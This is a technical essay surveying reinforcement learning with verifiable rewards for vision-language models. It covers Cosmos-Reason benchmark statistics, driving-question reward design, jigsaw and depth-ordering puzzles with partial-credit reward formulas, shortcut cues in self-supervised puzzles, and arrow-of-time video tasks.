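In *Cosmos-Reason1*, supervised fine-tuning raised the average benchmark score by about 10 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 5. BridgeData V2 and the driving benchmark account for three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the average change on the other benchmarks was 1.7 points. The paper's text describes an improvement on all the benchmarks, but the HoloAssist score fell by 3 points.

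That fall may be due to chance, because the embodied tests have only about 100 questions each. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. When two versions of a model answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If 25 of 100 switch, the standard error is about √25/100, or 5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. NVIDIA doesn't report the number of switches, so 25 is a guess. If it is right, the gain on BridgeData V2 is clearly larger than chance would explain, and the gain on driving is barely so. The other four embodied results, including the fall on HoloAssist, are compatible with no change.

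Some scores on 100 questions, such as 58.8, aren't whole numbers, which suggests NVIDIA averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the randomness from the model's responses, but a different set of 100 questions could still give a different result. The seven-test average is more reliable. Its standard error would be a little under 2 points on the same assumption, so a gain of 5 points is probably real.

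The gain is mostly on familiar material, however. Five of the six embodied tests come from the same datasets as the training questions, with the same kinds of scene and similar wording. The exception is RoboFail, a set of recordings of robot failures, where the model gained 2.4 points from SFT and 2.0 from reinforcement learning, but neither change can be distinguished from noise.

The results also don't show how much the human-made questions contributed. NVIDIA trained on all nine sources in one run, so practice on the generated puzzles may have helped or hurt performance on the robot questions. The scores don't separate better judgment from better formatting either, because a model that learns to put a single letter between the answer tags gains accuracy without understanding the videos any better.

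### A driving question with no good option

People who write answer options from a recording can leave out an obvious one. The driving question about the narrow two-way street, to which the trained model answered "none", has no option for continuing straight ahead, the most ordinary thing for a car to do there.

The model's answer may be the most sensible one available, but it scores zero, while a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. The test therefore penalises a model for identifying a flaw in a question, and training on this reward would push the model towards choosing a letter anyway.

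One remedy would be to replace the correct option in some questions with "none of these", which would then be the correct answer. A program could easily do this for questions that people have already checked. It would also have to add "none of these" as a wrong option in other questions, or the phrase would reveal the answer.

Some rewards discourage abstaining even more strongly. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026) trained Gemma-4-12B, a Google vision-language model, on WaymoQA, a set of human-annotated questions about driving scenes filmed with eight cameras. Their accuracy reward is +2 for the right option, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if the program can't find an option in the response. A format term adds or subtracts 0.5, and another term adds 0.25 if the program finds an option and subtracts 0.25 if it doesn't.

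A well-formed correct answer earns 2.75 and a well-formed wrong one earns −0.25. With four options, a blind guess earns 0.5 on average, while answering "None" earns at most −1.75. Penalizing "None" makes sense if the car's software needs one of the listed actions, but it also trains the model to guess instead of reporting uncertainty.

### A larger driving test

WaymoQA is large enough to settle two questions that the NVIDIA results leave open. Rickesh and colleagues drew on a pool of 12,297 training questions and tested the model on 5,519 others, from 54 scenes that don't appear in the training file they recovered. Like NVIDIA's team, they trained for 500 steps, but they sampled eight responses per question instead of nine. They prompted the model for only the answer, so it didn't write out any reasoning.

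Accuracy rose 1.65 points, from 73.78% to 75.43%. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.84 to 2.41 points, which accounts for the model's tendency to get questions about the same scene right or wrong together. A test of 100 questions would be too small to detect a gain of this size. The interval covers only this one trained model, and a second training run might do somewhat better or worse.

The gain also came almost entirely from choosing better options. The trained model corrected 215 answers and got 124 wrong that had been right. In 213 of the 215 corrections, the earlier answer was readable but wrong, and in the other two the program could not extract one. Better formatting could not have helped much, because the untrained model already gave a readable answer to all but four questions.

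The improvement looks larger in the training log, where the group reward rises from −2.75 to +2.75. The starting value is the lowest possible score, which a response gets only if it has no readable option and breaks the format. A model that gave readable answers to 99.9% of the test questions would not normally score this low, so either the prompt or the sampling must have differed at the start of training, or the first logged group was unusual. The rise in reward is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy improved.

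Accuracy rose by 5.93 points on routine perception and prediction but fell by 1.82 points on safety-critical prediction, such as whether a pedestrian will cross. Rickesh and colleagues argue that when a reward counts all questions equally, gains on common, easy cases can make up for losses on rare, dangerous ones.

The evidence for such a trade is weak. The fall is a net loss of 12 correct answers out of 659. If answers in this category switched between right and wrong at the same rate as in the whole test, chance would produce a swing that large about 6% of the time, so one such swing among 13 categories would not be surprising. The other four safety-critical categories improved, and the five together gained a net 17 correct answers. The gain on routine perception, a net 41 correct answers out of 691, is far too large to be chance.

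By the end of the run, the logged share of groups with identical rewards had reached 100%, so the model was no longer learning anything from the questions. Rickesh and colleagues propose multiplying the accuracy reward by a larger weight for safety-critical questions. In standard GRPO this would do very little, because all eight responses in a group answer the same question and so have the same weight, which dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes. The weight cancels exactly if the responses differ only in the accuracy term. If all eight rewards are identical, the advantages are zero whatever the weight. It would work better to apply the weight after the division, or to sample the safety-critical questions more often, which is in effect what NVIDIA did with its small robot sets.

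### Letting rules write the questions

The manual check is much less important when a question is about something the clip shows rather than something that hasn't happened yet. *VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to produce about 27,000 training examples without manual work on each one. Some come from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of kitchen videos in which annotators had already marked when each action starts and ends. A rule generates questions about what the person did immediately before or after one action, or about the order of four actions. Other rules turn object positions, camera positions and recorded routes into questions about directions and navigation.

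If a person in the video opens the fridge and then takes out the milk, "take out the milk" is the answer. "Take out the eggs" is a fair distractor because it would have been just as sensible but isn't what the video shows. The options can also all come from one labelling scheme, which should keep them at a similar level of detail.

Two reviewers checked the result by watching the videos for 800 examples and answering the questions without seeing the answer key. Their answers matched the key 97.9% of the time. An error rate of about 2% is small compared with the rewards from guessing.

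People still did the original labelling, but the cost no longer rises with each new question. However, these questions don't test prediction. A robot has to choose its next action before there is any video of that action, so a model could be very good at reporting the order of past events and still choose badly.

The labels also make it possible to check some of the reasoning. The model has to list its intermediate steps in a fixed format, for example the events in order, and a program compares them with steps calculated from the labels:

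$$R_p = \frac{2K}{N+M}$$

$N$ is the number of steps the model lists, $M$ is the number in the reference, and $K$ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both. If the reference has four steps and the model swaps two neighbouring ones, $K$ is 3 and the score is 0.75. The full reward multiplies this score by 0.45, then adds 0.40 for the right letter, 0.05 for a valid format, and another 0.10 if both the answer and all the steps are right.

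A response that guesses the right letter but gets every step wrong then earns 0.45, less than the 0.50 for one that gets every step right but chooses the wrong letter. A reward based only on the final answer would give the first response full marks and the second nothing.

Ma and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen3-VL-8B, after the same short round of supervised fine-tuning on 1,600 examples. On 1,000 test questions, the original model chose the right option 39.9% of the time. Training with only the accuracy reward raised this to 52.3%, and adding the reward for steps raised it to 55.8%. The share of responses with both the right answer and entirely correct steps rose from 9.3% to 22.2% with the accuracy reward alone, and to 22.9% with both rewards.

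The reward for steps improved the answers slightly and changed the number of flawless responses by only seven in 1,000 questions. Most of the improvement in complete responses came with the accuracy reward and the earlier SFT, which had already shown the model what correct steps look like. More than half of the right answers still had at least one missing, extra or wrong step.

### Cosmos-Reason2 and Cosmos 3

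NVIDIA has since released two successors to Cosmos-Reason1 but has disclosed less about the rewards used to train them. *Cosmos-Reason2* was first released in December 2025. Its documentation states that the model was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe the reward rules. It also states that the model understands world dynamics "without human annotations", which seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's own account of its annotators, unless the phrase refers only to how people use the finished model.

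The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists its training data as that of Cosmos-Reason1 plus newer datasets, with labels from a mixture of automatic methods and sensors. It compares each model with the Qwen3-VL model of the same size. On the common-sense test from Cosmos-Reason1, the 32-billion-parameter version scores 65.89%, compared with 63.41% for Qwen3-VL. On the embodied test, the scores are 75.25% and 59.34%.

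The large lead on the embodied test doesn't extend to ERQA, a test of robot reasoning from Google. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 45.25% on it, slightly below Qwen3-VL's 46.50%, and the eight-billion-parameter models tie at 44.00%. On Where2Place, a test of choosing where to put an object, the larger version leads by 5 points and the smaller one trails by 3. This fits the RoboFail result for Cosmos-Reason1, where training helped most on questions from the same sources as the training data.

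NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 models can generate video and robot actions as well as answer questions. NVIDIA trained the question-answering part with pre-training and SFT, and describes no reinforcement learning for it. People still did much of the labelling. In one set of household videos, annotators marked actions lasting 1.8 seconds on average and described each in about 14 words, which fixed the level of detail at the labelling stage. A larger collection of 55,000 videos has 743,000 events with start and end times. Another 83,000 examples, from a household simulator, each contain a scene, a list of candidate actions and the correct action. These are much like the questions NVIDIA once checked by hand, but NVIDIA now uses them as demonstrations for the model to imitate.

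*Cosmos 3* gives scores for several models on the two tests from Cosmos-Reason1, along with ERQA:

| Model | Embodied reasoning | Physical common sense | ERQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 74.1 | 66.4 | 51.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 74.9 | 65.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.3 | 63.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 |

Cosmos 3 Super, which starts from Qwen3-VL 32B, nearly matches Cosmos-Reason2 on the embodied test without a reinforcement-learning stage of its own. With enough labelled examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can apparently work as well on these questions as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't controlled, because the training data differ and Cosmos 3 was trained on 2.2 million examples in SFT alone.

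Small differences in this table mean little, because NVIDIA's two accounts differ by about 2 points on both Qwen3-VL 32B's embodied score and Cosmos-Reason2's ERQA score. One account reports 38.78% for Qwen3-VL 32B and the other reports 18.4% on what appears to be the same small driving test about stopping.

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and NVIDIA's models is much larger than that, and which one leads depends on the test. Gemini trails Cosmos-Reason2 by 14 points on NVIDIA's embodied questions but leads it by 22 on ERQA. Each company's model does better on that company's own test, so neither result is neutral. But Gemini also leads on NVIDIA's common-sense questions, which suggests that the Cosmos models' high embodied scores are due in good part to training on the same robot and driving datasets.

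## Puzzles made by shuffling patches and clips

A program that shuffles the pieces of a picture or a video can store the original order as the answer key. One photograph cut into nine pieces can supply many questions, because the pieces have 362,880 possible orders.

When the order is random, the wording of the question also gives no hint of the answer. Every order is equally likely, so a model can beat chance only by using the pieces. It may still use them in a trivial way, for example by matching the edges of neighbouring tiles.

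The question has to specify how to write the answer. Suppose a program shows three clips that were originally third, first and second. Wang and colleagues ask for the original place of each piece, which gives "3, 1, 2". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, ask for the labels of the pieces in their original order, which gives "2, 3, 1". The two answers describe the same solution but differ in every position, so a model that orders the clips correctly but uses the wrong convention gets no accuracy reward.

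The stored order is always the original one, but the pieces don't always give enough information to recover it. Two tiles of clear sky can look identical, as can two clips of a parked car, and the rule still marks an answer wrong if it swaps them.

### NVIDIA's patch puzzle

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* makes a puzzle by cutting the first frame of a video into a 2×2 grid. It does the same with seven other images, shuffles the 32 patches and shows each one as a frame of a clip. The model then has to pick, for example, the patch that was to the right of the first one in the original picture. The published example has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

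This puzzle tests only spatial layout, although the paper's introduction refers to "shuffled spatiotemporal video patches". All four patches of a picture come from the same instant, and the 32 frames are in no meaningful order. The video format can mislead the model. In the example, the first patch shows a shirtless man exercising. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose Frame 2 because it came directly after Frame 1. After reinforcement learning, it looked for similar patches and correctly chose Frame 11, which shows the same man in a similar room.

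The trained model's reasoning explains why Frame 11 belongs to the same picture, but not why it belongs on the right. If the other three options come from other pictures, a model can answer correctly by picking the frame that matches and ignoring the word "right" in the question. NVIDIA doesn't describe how it chose the wrong options, so it is unclear how many puzzles a model can solve this way.

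The examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could be solved without comparing the patches in detail. A vision-language model captioned each of the 32 patches, DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the puzzle from the captions alone, and the team kept only the examples that DeepSeek-R1 got right. This produced about 11,000 examples from 3,000 pictures. In some examples, the task was only to identify which frames came from the same picture as the first frame.

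On 100 test puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.2% before NVIDIA's training, 85.4% after SFT and 94.0% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from SFT, but reinforcement learning removed more than half of the remaining errors. With only 100 test puzzles, the gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain by several points. Reinforcement learning used 3,998 puzzles, each about 1.8 times on average.

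### Jigsaws with two pieces

Wang and colleagues made each puzzle by cutting up a single photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, so matching pictures doesn't help. A "full" question asks for the original position of every piece, and the accuracy reward is the share of correct positions. A "pair" question asks how two of the pieces were placed relative to each other. It has two options if the pieces form a single row or column and eight if they form a grid, and the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct format adds 0.5.

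Training used only two-piece puzzles, and testing used larger ones. The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it writes out its reasoning. A full question counts as correct only if every piece is in place.

| Puzzle | Pair: chance | Before | After | Full: chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×1 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 97.8 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 97.3 |
| 3×1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 61.7 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
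| 4×1 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 2×2 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The model learned the two-piece puzzle almost perfectly, but little of that carried over to larger puzzles. In a strip of three pieces, two thirds of all pairs were neighbours in the original picture. A model that placed every pair of neighbours correctly and guessed on the rest would score 83% on the pair questions, but this one scored 61.7%. On pair questions about 2×2 puzzles, it did no better than before training.

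Wu and colleagues say the earlier method struggles even with 2×2 jigsaws. That fairly describes these scores, but this model had never practised 2×2 puzzles, so the scores don't show that models can't learn them. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2×2 puzzles, but report only how it did on other visual tasks.

GPT-4o scored 77% on NVIDIA's puzzle without any training for it, while its successor GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% on Wang and colleagues' 2×2 pair questions. After correcting for lucky guesses with the formula for multiple-choice scores, this corresponds to knowing about 69% and 9% of the answers. The models and formats differ, but a gap this large suggests that solving NVIDIA's puzzle mostly requires recognising which patches belong together, not working out where they go.

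Some of the gain on the training puzzles came from learning the answer format rather than from seeing better. Accuracy on full two-piece puzzles before training was 25.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so many answers must have been unreadable or in the wrong form. Qwen2-VL-2B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, is an extreme case. Its reward rose quickly, but only because it learned the format, and its accuracy on a two-option puzzle never rose above the 50% expected from guessing.

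### Gains on other tasks, with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested whether the puzzles improve other visual skills, using four sets of questions on topics such as counting, distance and spatial relations. They trained each model twice, once to reason before answering and once to answer directly. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

| Model | With reasoning | Direct answers |
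|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6 → 72.0 | 80.0 → 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.6 → 60.9 | 69.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 53.9 → 60.0 | 66.2 → 67.7 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 43.4 → 56.7 | 61.1 → 71.0 |

The gains with reasoning are larger but start from a much lower level. All four models scored lower after training with reasoning than they did untrained when answering directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that these gains may be superficial, because the models learn to ignore their reasoning. A model that reasons badly can improve a lot by ignoring its reasoning, without learning anything new about images.

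Direct answers are a better measure of what the puzzles taught, and the results on them are mixed. The largest model gained 0.1 points. InternVL gained 9.9 points, but about 8 of them came from one counting test with 200 images, where its score rose from 51.0% to 83.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B benefited most clearly, improving by 3 to 7 points on three of the four tests.

The choice of puzzle made less difference. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered directly, it averaged 73.2% after training on pair questions and 72.7% after training on full questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this small advantage to pair questions being similar to the tests, which also offer options and ask about spatial relations. Larger puzzles helped more when the model answered directly. With reasoning, two-piece puzzles were the best single size, but a mixture of two-piece and three-piece puzzles was slightly better.

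Because the puzzles need no labels, a model can also train on pictures from the target test. Training on puzzles made from the indoor scenes of SAT, one of the four tests, gave a SAT score 1.4 points higher than training on COCO. Adding the test pictures, without their questions or answers, raised the score by another 0.4 points. But both versions had a lower average over the four tests than training on COCO.

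When the 3B model was trained with SFT to imitate the correct answers to the same puzzles, its average stayed at 69.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 73.2%. SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave only 69.9%. These models learned the answer format quickly, so they didn't need SFT to teach it.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Wang and colleagues give examples of the growing mismatch between the written reasoning and the answers. In one, the two patches are the left and right halves of a photograph of a meal. The model argues that the patch with the rice should stay on the left because rice comes first on a tray, but then correctly chooses the option that puts the other patch there. In another, the patches show the upper and lower body of a frisbee player. The model concludes that patch 2 belongs above patch 1, then correctly answers that it belongs below. These models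 mostly seem to see the answer directly, so the written reasoning has no effect on the reward and can come to contradict the answer.

InternVL2.5-2B's responses became much shorter during training, and the reasoning section often contained only the final answer. This was enough to receive the format reward.

Wang and colleagues also counted words that suggest a model is checking its work, such as "recheck" and "reevaluate". These words became more common during training and with larger puzzles, but still appeared only about once in several hundred responses. They are poor evidence of careful reasoning, because they became more common while the reasoning became less connected to the answer.

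### Nine tiles, six clips and six depths

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on much harder puzzles of three kinds, with a separate training run for each. For the image puzzles, they cut 118,000 COCO photographs into 3×3 grids. For the video puzzles, they divided 100,000 videos, each at least 24 seconds long, into six clips of equal length and showed the model up to 12 frames from each clip. The model had to put the tiles or clips back in order.

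In the third puzzle, six numbered points appear on a picture of a room, and the model has to order them from nearest to farthest. The correct order comes from a camera that measures depth. Shuffling only hides that order, so this isn't really a jigsaw. To keep the order clear, any two points are at least 40 pixels apart and differ in depth by more than 20 centimetres. This method produced 300,000 training questions.

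The model wrote 16 responses to each puzzle, with reasoning. Each response got 0.2 for the correct format and up to 1 for accuracy, but a response in the wrong format got nothing. On the image tests, Wu and colleagues had the trained model answer directly, because reasoning lowered the scores of some models on such tests.

Training on the image puzzle raised scores on all 13 image tests, by 3.2 points on average. The largest gains were about 6 points, on two tests of fine visual detail and one of relative depth. The average gain is much larger than the 0.1 points that Wang and colleagues found for the same starting model with direct answers. The two teams used mostly different tests, but both used MMVP, a set of 300 questions about details that models often miss. Wang and colleagues' two-piece puzzles lowered the MMVP score by 0.3 points, and the nine-piece puzzles raised it by 6.0, although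 the teams evidently scored it differently.

Training on the video puzzle also raised scores on all 13 video tests, by about 2 points on average whether the model saw 16 or 64 frames. The largest gain was 5 to 6 points on AoTBench, which tests whether models notice the direction of time. Showing the untrained model 64 frames instead of 16 raised its average by 4.0 points, twice as much as the training did.

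Training on depth ordering raised the score on DA-2K, a test of relative depth, from 54.5% to 71.6%, but DA-2K is close to the training task. The rise from 48.7% to 64.0% on SAT-Real, a test of spatial reasoning, looks more like transfer. Scores on the other six tests rose by 2.2 points on average.

In two other spatial puzzles, the model matched views of a room either to descriptions of how the camera had moved or to positions on a map seen from above. Both puzzles raised the SAT-Real score by 13 to 16 points, as depth ordering did, but they brought smaller gains on the other tests and lowered some scores. Almost any spatial practice seems to help on SAT-Real, perhaps partly by teaching the model how to handle that kind of question. Wu and colleagues suspect that the two puzzles helped less on the other tests because the model's grasp of three-dimensional space was too weak to begin with.

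### What made the harder puzzles work

The model also improved with easier puzzles, which used 2×2 images or four clips, but clearly less than with harder ones. Harder puzzles presumably force it to use more of the picture, while two halves of a photograph often differ in an obvious way, with one showing sky and the other ground.

The model didn't need to master the puzzles to benefit from the training. In *VideoSSR*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave Wu and colleagues' trained video model new puzzles, in which the shuffled segments formed one continuous video. It put all the segments in order in 20.3% of six-segment puzzles and 5.0% of eight-segment puzzles, up from 0.7% and 0% before the puzzle training. The unfamiliar presentation may have lowered these scores, but the model was probably still far from solving most puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

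SFT on the image puzzle raised the average over the 13 tests by 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for reinforcement learning. SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning on two tests, but lost 5.3 points on one that asks the model to locate objects. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT makes the model specialise in jigsaws. Reinforcement learning may not have the same advantage in other visual training, since Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, found SFT ahead on questions about simulated collisions.

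Training on the image puzzle also improved ThinkLite-VL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Its average score on visual tests rose from 59.7% to 61.6%. Its scores rose by 2 to 4 points on two of five reasoning tests and fell by less than one point on the other three, so the puzzle training did little or no harm to its earlier skills. In this run, unlike the others, Wu and colleagues penalized the model for drifting away from its starting version.

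### How much credit a partly correct order should get

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) uses this rule for a model that solves puzzles by writing code to move the pieces. The model also earns a reward for using few moves, but only if it solves the puzzle, because otherwise it could earn that reward by giving up early.

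With nine tiles, a blind guess is perfect only once in 362,880 attempts, so under the strict rule nearly every group of 16 guesses scores all zeros, leaving no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. Wu and colleagues found that their model didn't learn the 3×3 puzzle without partial credit. Six clips have only 720 possible orders, so a group of 16 blind guesses contains a perfect one about 2% of the time.

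Wu and colleagues give partial credit for pieces in exactly the right place. If $c$ of $K$ pieces are correct, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = K \\ \gamma\, c/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.2. Wang and colleagues use the same share without a discount, as does *PuzzleCraft* (2025).

He and colleagues instead measure how far each piece is from its correct place:

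$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_k |\hat{p}_k - p_k|}{E_{\max}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the correct position of piece $k$, $\hat{p}_k$ is the position in the model's answer, and $E_{\max}$ is the total for a completely reversed order, which is 18 for six clips.

Sadhu and Cooper use Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs in the right relative order minus the number in the wrong one, divided by the number of all pairs. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

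$$R = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

For a complete answer, this equals the share of pairs in the right order. Six clips form 15 pairs.

A random order of six clips puts one clip in the right place on average. That gives an average reward of 1/6, or 0.17, without the discount and about 0.03 with it. Each clip is 1.94 places off on average, or 11.7 places for all six, so the displacement rule gives 1 − 11.7/18, or 0.35. On average, half of the pairs are in the right order, so the Kendall rule gives 0.5. The table shows the reward each rule gives for some example answers when the correct order is 1 to 6.

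| Answer | Exact places | Exact places, discounted | Displacement | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 6 2 3 4 5 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 3 4 5 6 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, on average | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The high average rewards for random answers matter less than they might seem to, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect. Training depends on how a rule ranks the answers within a group and on the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

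Counting exact places rewards the model only for putting pieces in their correct positions. Swapping two neighbouring clips therefore scores the same as swapping the first with the last, although the second mistake distorts the story far more. The answer "2 3 4 5 6 1" scores zero, even though only the earliest clip is out of order. The Kendall rule gives this answer 0.67 because it rewards putting pairs of clips in the right order. Displacement falls between the two rules and rewards placing pieces close to their correct positions.

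The relative order of clips is usually what matters in a video, so the Kendall rule seems the most natural choice. It suits images less well. If the model lists a 3×3 grid row by row, tile 3 is at the top right and tile 4 is at the middle left. These tiles are next to each other in the list but on opposite sides of the picture, so both displacement and Kendall would treat swapping them as a minor error.

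Displacement and Kendall also reward hedging. Suppose a model can put five clips in order but can only guess where the sixth belongs. Putting it in the middle leaves it 1.5 places off on average, compared with 2.5 at either end. The exact-place rule without a discount also favors the middle. The sixth clip has the same one-in-six chance of being right anywhere, but a wrong guess also shifts some of the other clips, and a guess in the middle shifts fewer on average.

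### What the discount does

Wu and colleagues say the discount stops the model from valuing partial matches too highly. But when a group has no perfect answer and all its responses have the right format, the discount has almost no effect, because it shrinks every accuracy reward to a fifth and dividing by the standard deviation then undoes the shrinking.

The discount matters once a group contains a perfect answer. Suppose one of 16 responses orders all six clips correctly, another gets four right and the other 14 get one right each. Without the discount, the perfect answer has an advantage of +3.29 and the one with four right has +1.83, so training strongly reinforces both. With the discount, the advantages are +3.85 and +0.14, so training reinforces almost only the perfect answer. The rule therefore rewards partial progress while the model can't solve a puzzle and automatically shifts to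 rewarding mainly complete solutions once it can.

He and colleagues compared their displacement rule with strict scoring by training Qwen3-VL-8B only on video jigsaws. On VCRBench, which asks models to put the clips of a procedure in order, the model's score rose from 7.4% to 13.4% after training with strict scoring and to 15.9% with the displacement rule. Partial credit helped, but the model could evidently learn without it. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues compared different kinds of partial credit, so it is unclear which kind works best.

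Partial credit also needs a rule for malformed answers. A model that answers "1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1" always has exactly one clip in the right place. A random ordering does equally well on average, but repeating a number can score higher when the model has partial information. If it has narrowed clip 2 down to first or second place, writing "2" in both places guarantees one match, while a valid ordering gets 0.6 matches in those two places on average. Wu and colleagues give no accuracy reward to any answer that isn't a valid permutation. Sadhu and Cooper allow incomplete answers but count every pair with a missing clip as wrong, so leaving out a difficult clip doesn't help.

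### Edges and colour fringes

A model can also place the pieces correctly for uninteresting reasons. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained an image network to predict which of eight positions one patch occupied relative to another, a task much like a 2×2 pair question. Because lines and textures that continue from one patch into the next can reveal the answer, Doersch et al. left a gap of about half a patch between the two and randomly shifted each patch by up to seven pixels.

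The network still learned to use an unexpected cue. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, so in many photographs the green image is a little smaller than the red and blue ones. This leaves faint coloured fringes that vary with distance from the centre. The network could use these fringes to locate each patch in the original photograph and compare the two positions, without recognising anything in the picture.

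Doersch and colleagues noticed this when the network judged patches to be similar because they came from the same part of a photograph, regardless of what they showed. To check, they trained another network to predict a patch's position in the whole picture. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Shifting green and magenta towards grey raised the error to 0.321. Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise worked about as well in the main task. A later fix, in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), blurs the colour information but leaves the brightness sharp, which removes the fringes and keeps most of the colours.

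Noroozi and Favaro measured how much such cues matter in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016). They trained networks on 3×3 jigsaws with three precautions: a gap between the tiles, equal brightness and contrast in every tile, and small random shifts of the colour channels. They then removed one precaution at a time and retrained each network to detect objects.

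| Precaution removed | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Object detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 52.6 |
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| Equal brightness and contrast | 90 | 43.5 |
| Colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |

Every cue made the network better at the puzzle but worse at the task the puzzle was meant to prepare it for. The change in puzzle score also doesn't reliably show how much harm a cue does. When brightness and contrast were not equalized, the puzzle score rose by only 2 points, but the object detection score fell by 9.

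These results come from small networks trained only on the puzzles. Vision-language models start with a trained vision encoder, so they may rely less on such cues or may exploit them better. Wu and colleagues cut their image tiles without a gap and mention no correction for colour or brightness, so all three cues were available. Their model still improved on other tests, which shows that it learned something useful. Retraining it with gaps between the tiles would show whether the cues limited these gains.

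NVIDIA's puzzle has a related weakness because it mixes patches from eight images. A model can narrow down the candidates by colour and lighting before using what the patches show. Doersch and colleagues rejected the task of spotting a patch from a different image, and used only patches from the same image, because colours and lighting alone would make that task trivial.

### Matching frames in shuffled videos

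If a program cuts a video into clips without leaving gaps, the last frame of one clip looks almost the same as the first frame of the next. A model can then order the clips by matching these frames, much as it can match the edges of neighboring image patches, without following what happens in the video.

To prevent this, Wu and colleagues remove 5% of the frames from each end of every clip. For a one-minute video, each clip lasts ten seconds, so the gap between neighbouring clips is one second. Trimming removes nearly identical frames, but the gap isn't much longer than the spacing between the frames given to the model. Twelve frames spread over the remaining nine seconds are about 0.8 seconds apart, so the step from one clip to the next is at most about twice the step within a clip. In a slow scene, the frames on either side of the gap will still look very similar.

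Some of this matching is legitimate. A model that matches a hand reaching for a cup at the end of one clip to the hand lifting it at the start of another has understood part of the action. But it could also match the position of the camera or the brightness of the room, and the reward would be the same. A longer gap between clips would make such matching harder, but it would also make more puzzles ambiguous, because the missing footage may determine the order.

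## Telling whether a video runs forward or backward

Reversing a clip takes even less work than shuffling one. A program reverses the order of the frames and stores "backward" as the answer to the question "Which way does the video run?" The original clip can be used for a second question, with the answer "forward". Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

The task works because many everyday processes run only one way. Poured milk falls, a dropped glass breaks and smoke spreads. The basic equations of physics work both forward and backward in time. But the pieces of a glass can lie scattered in far more ways than they can fit together, so nobody sees them reassemble. Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, give the example of a snooker break. For the break to happen in reverse, the red balls would need exactly the right positions, speeds and spins to come together,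 stop and send the cue ball back.

Other motions look normal both forward and backward. Pickup and colleagues list automatic doors, bending fingers and bounces that lose little energy. A swinging pendulum or an empty street is also hard to judge. The program still stores an answer for such a clip, although nothing in the picture supports it.

### Clips that people can't judge

Many clips are hard to judge. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes in both directions. In 148 of the clips, something moved back and forth, and people judged their direction correctly only 61.1% of the time. They were right 81 to 85% of the time for clips of falling, spreading, forward movement, cutting and adding things. They also tended to answer "forward", misjudging 39% of reversed clips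 but only 9% of forward ones. Matta and colleagues removed the back-and-forth clips to make a test called AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, which has 212 clips in both directions. People score 89.2% on it.

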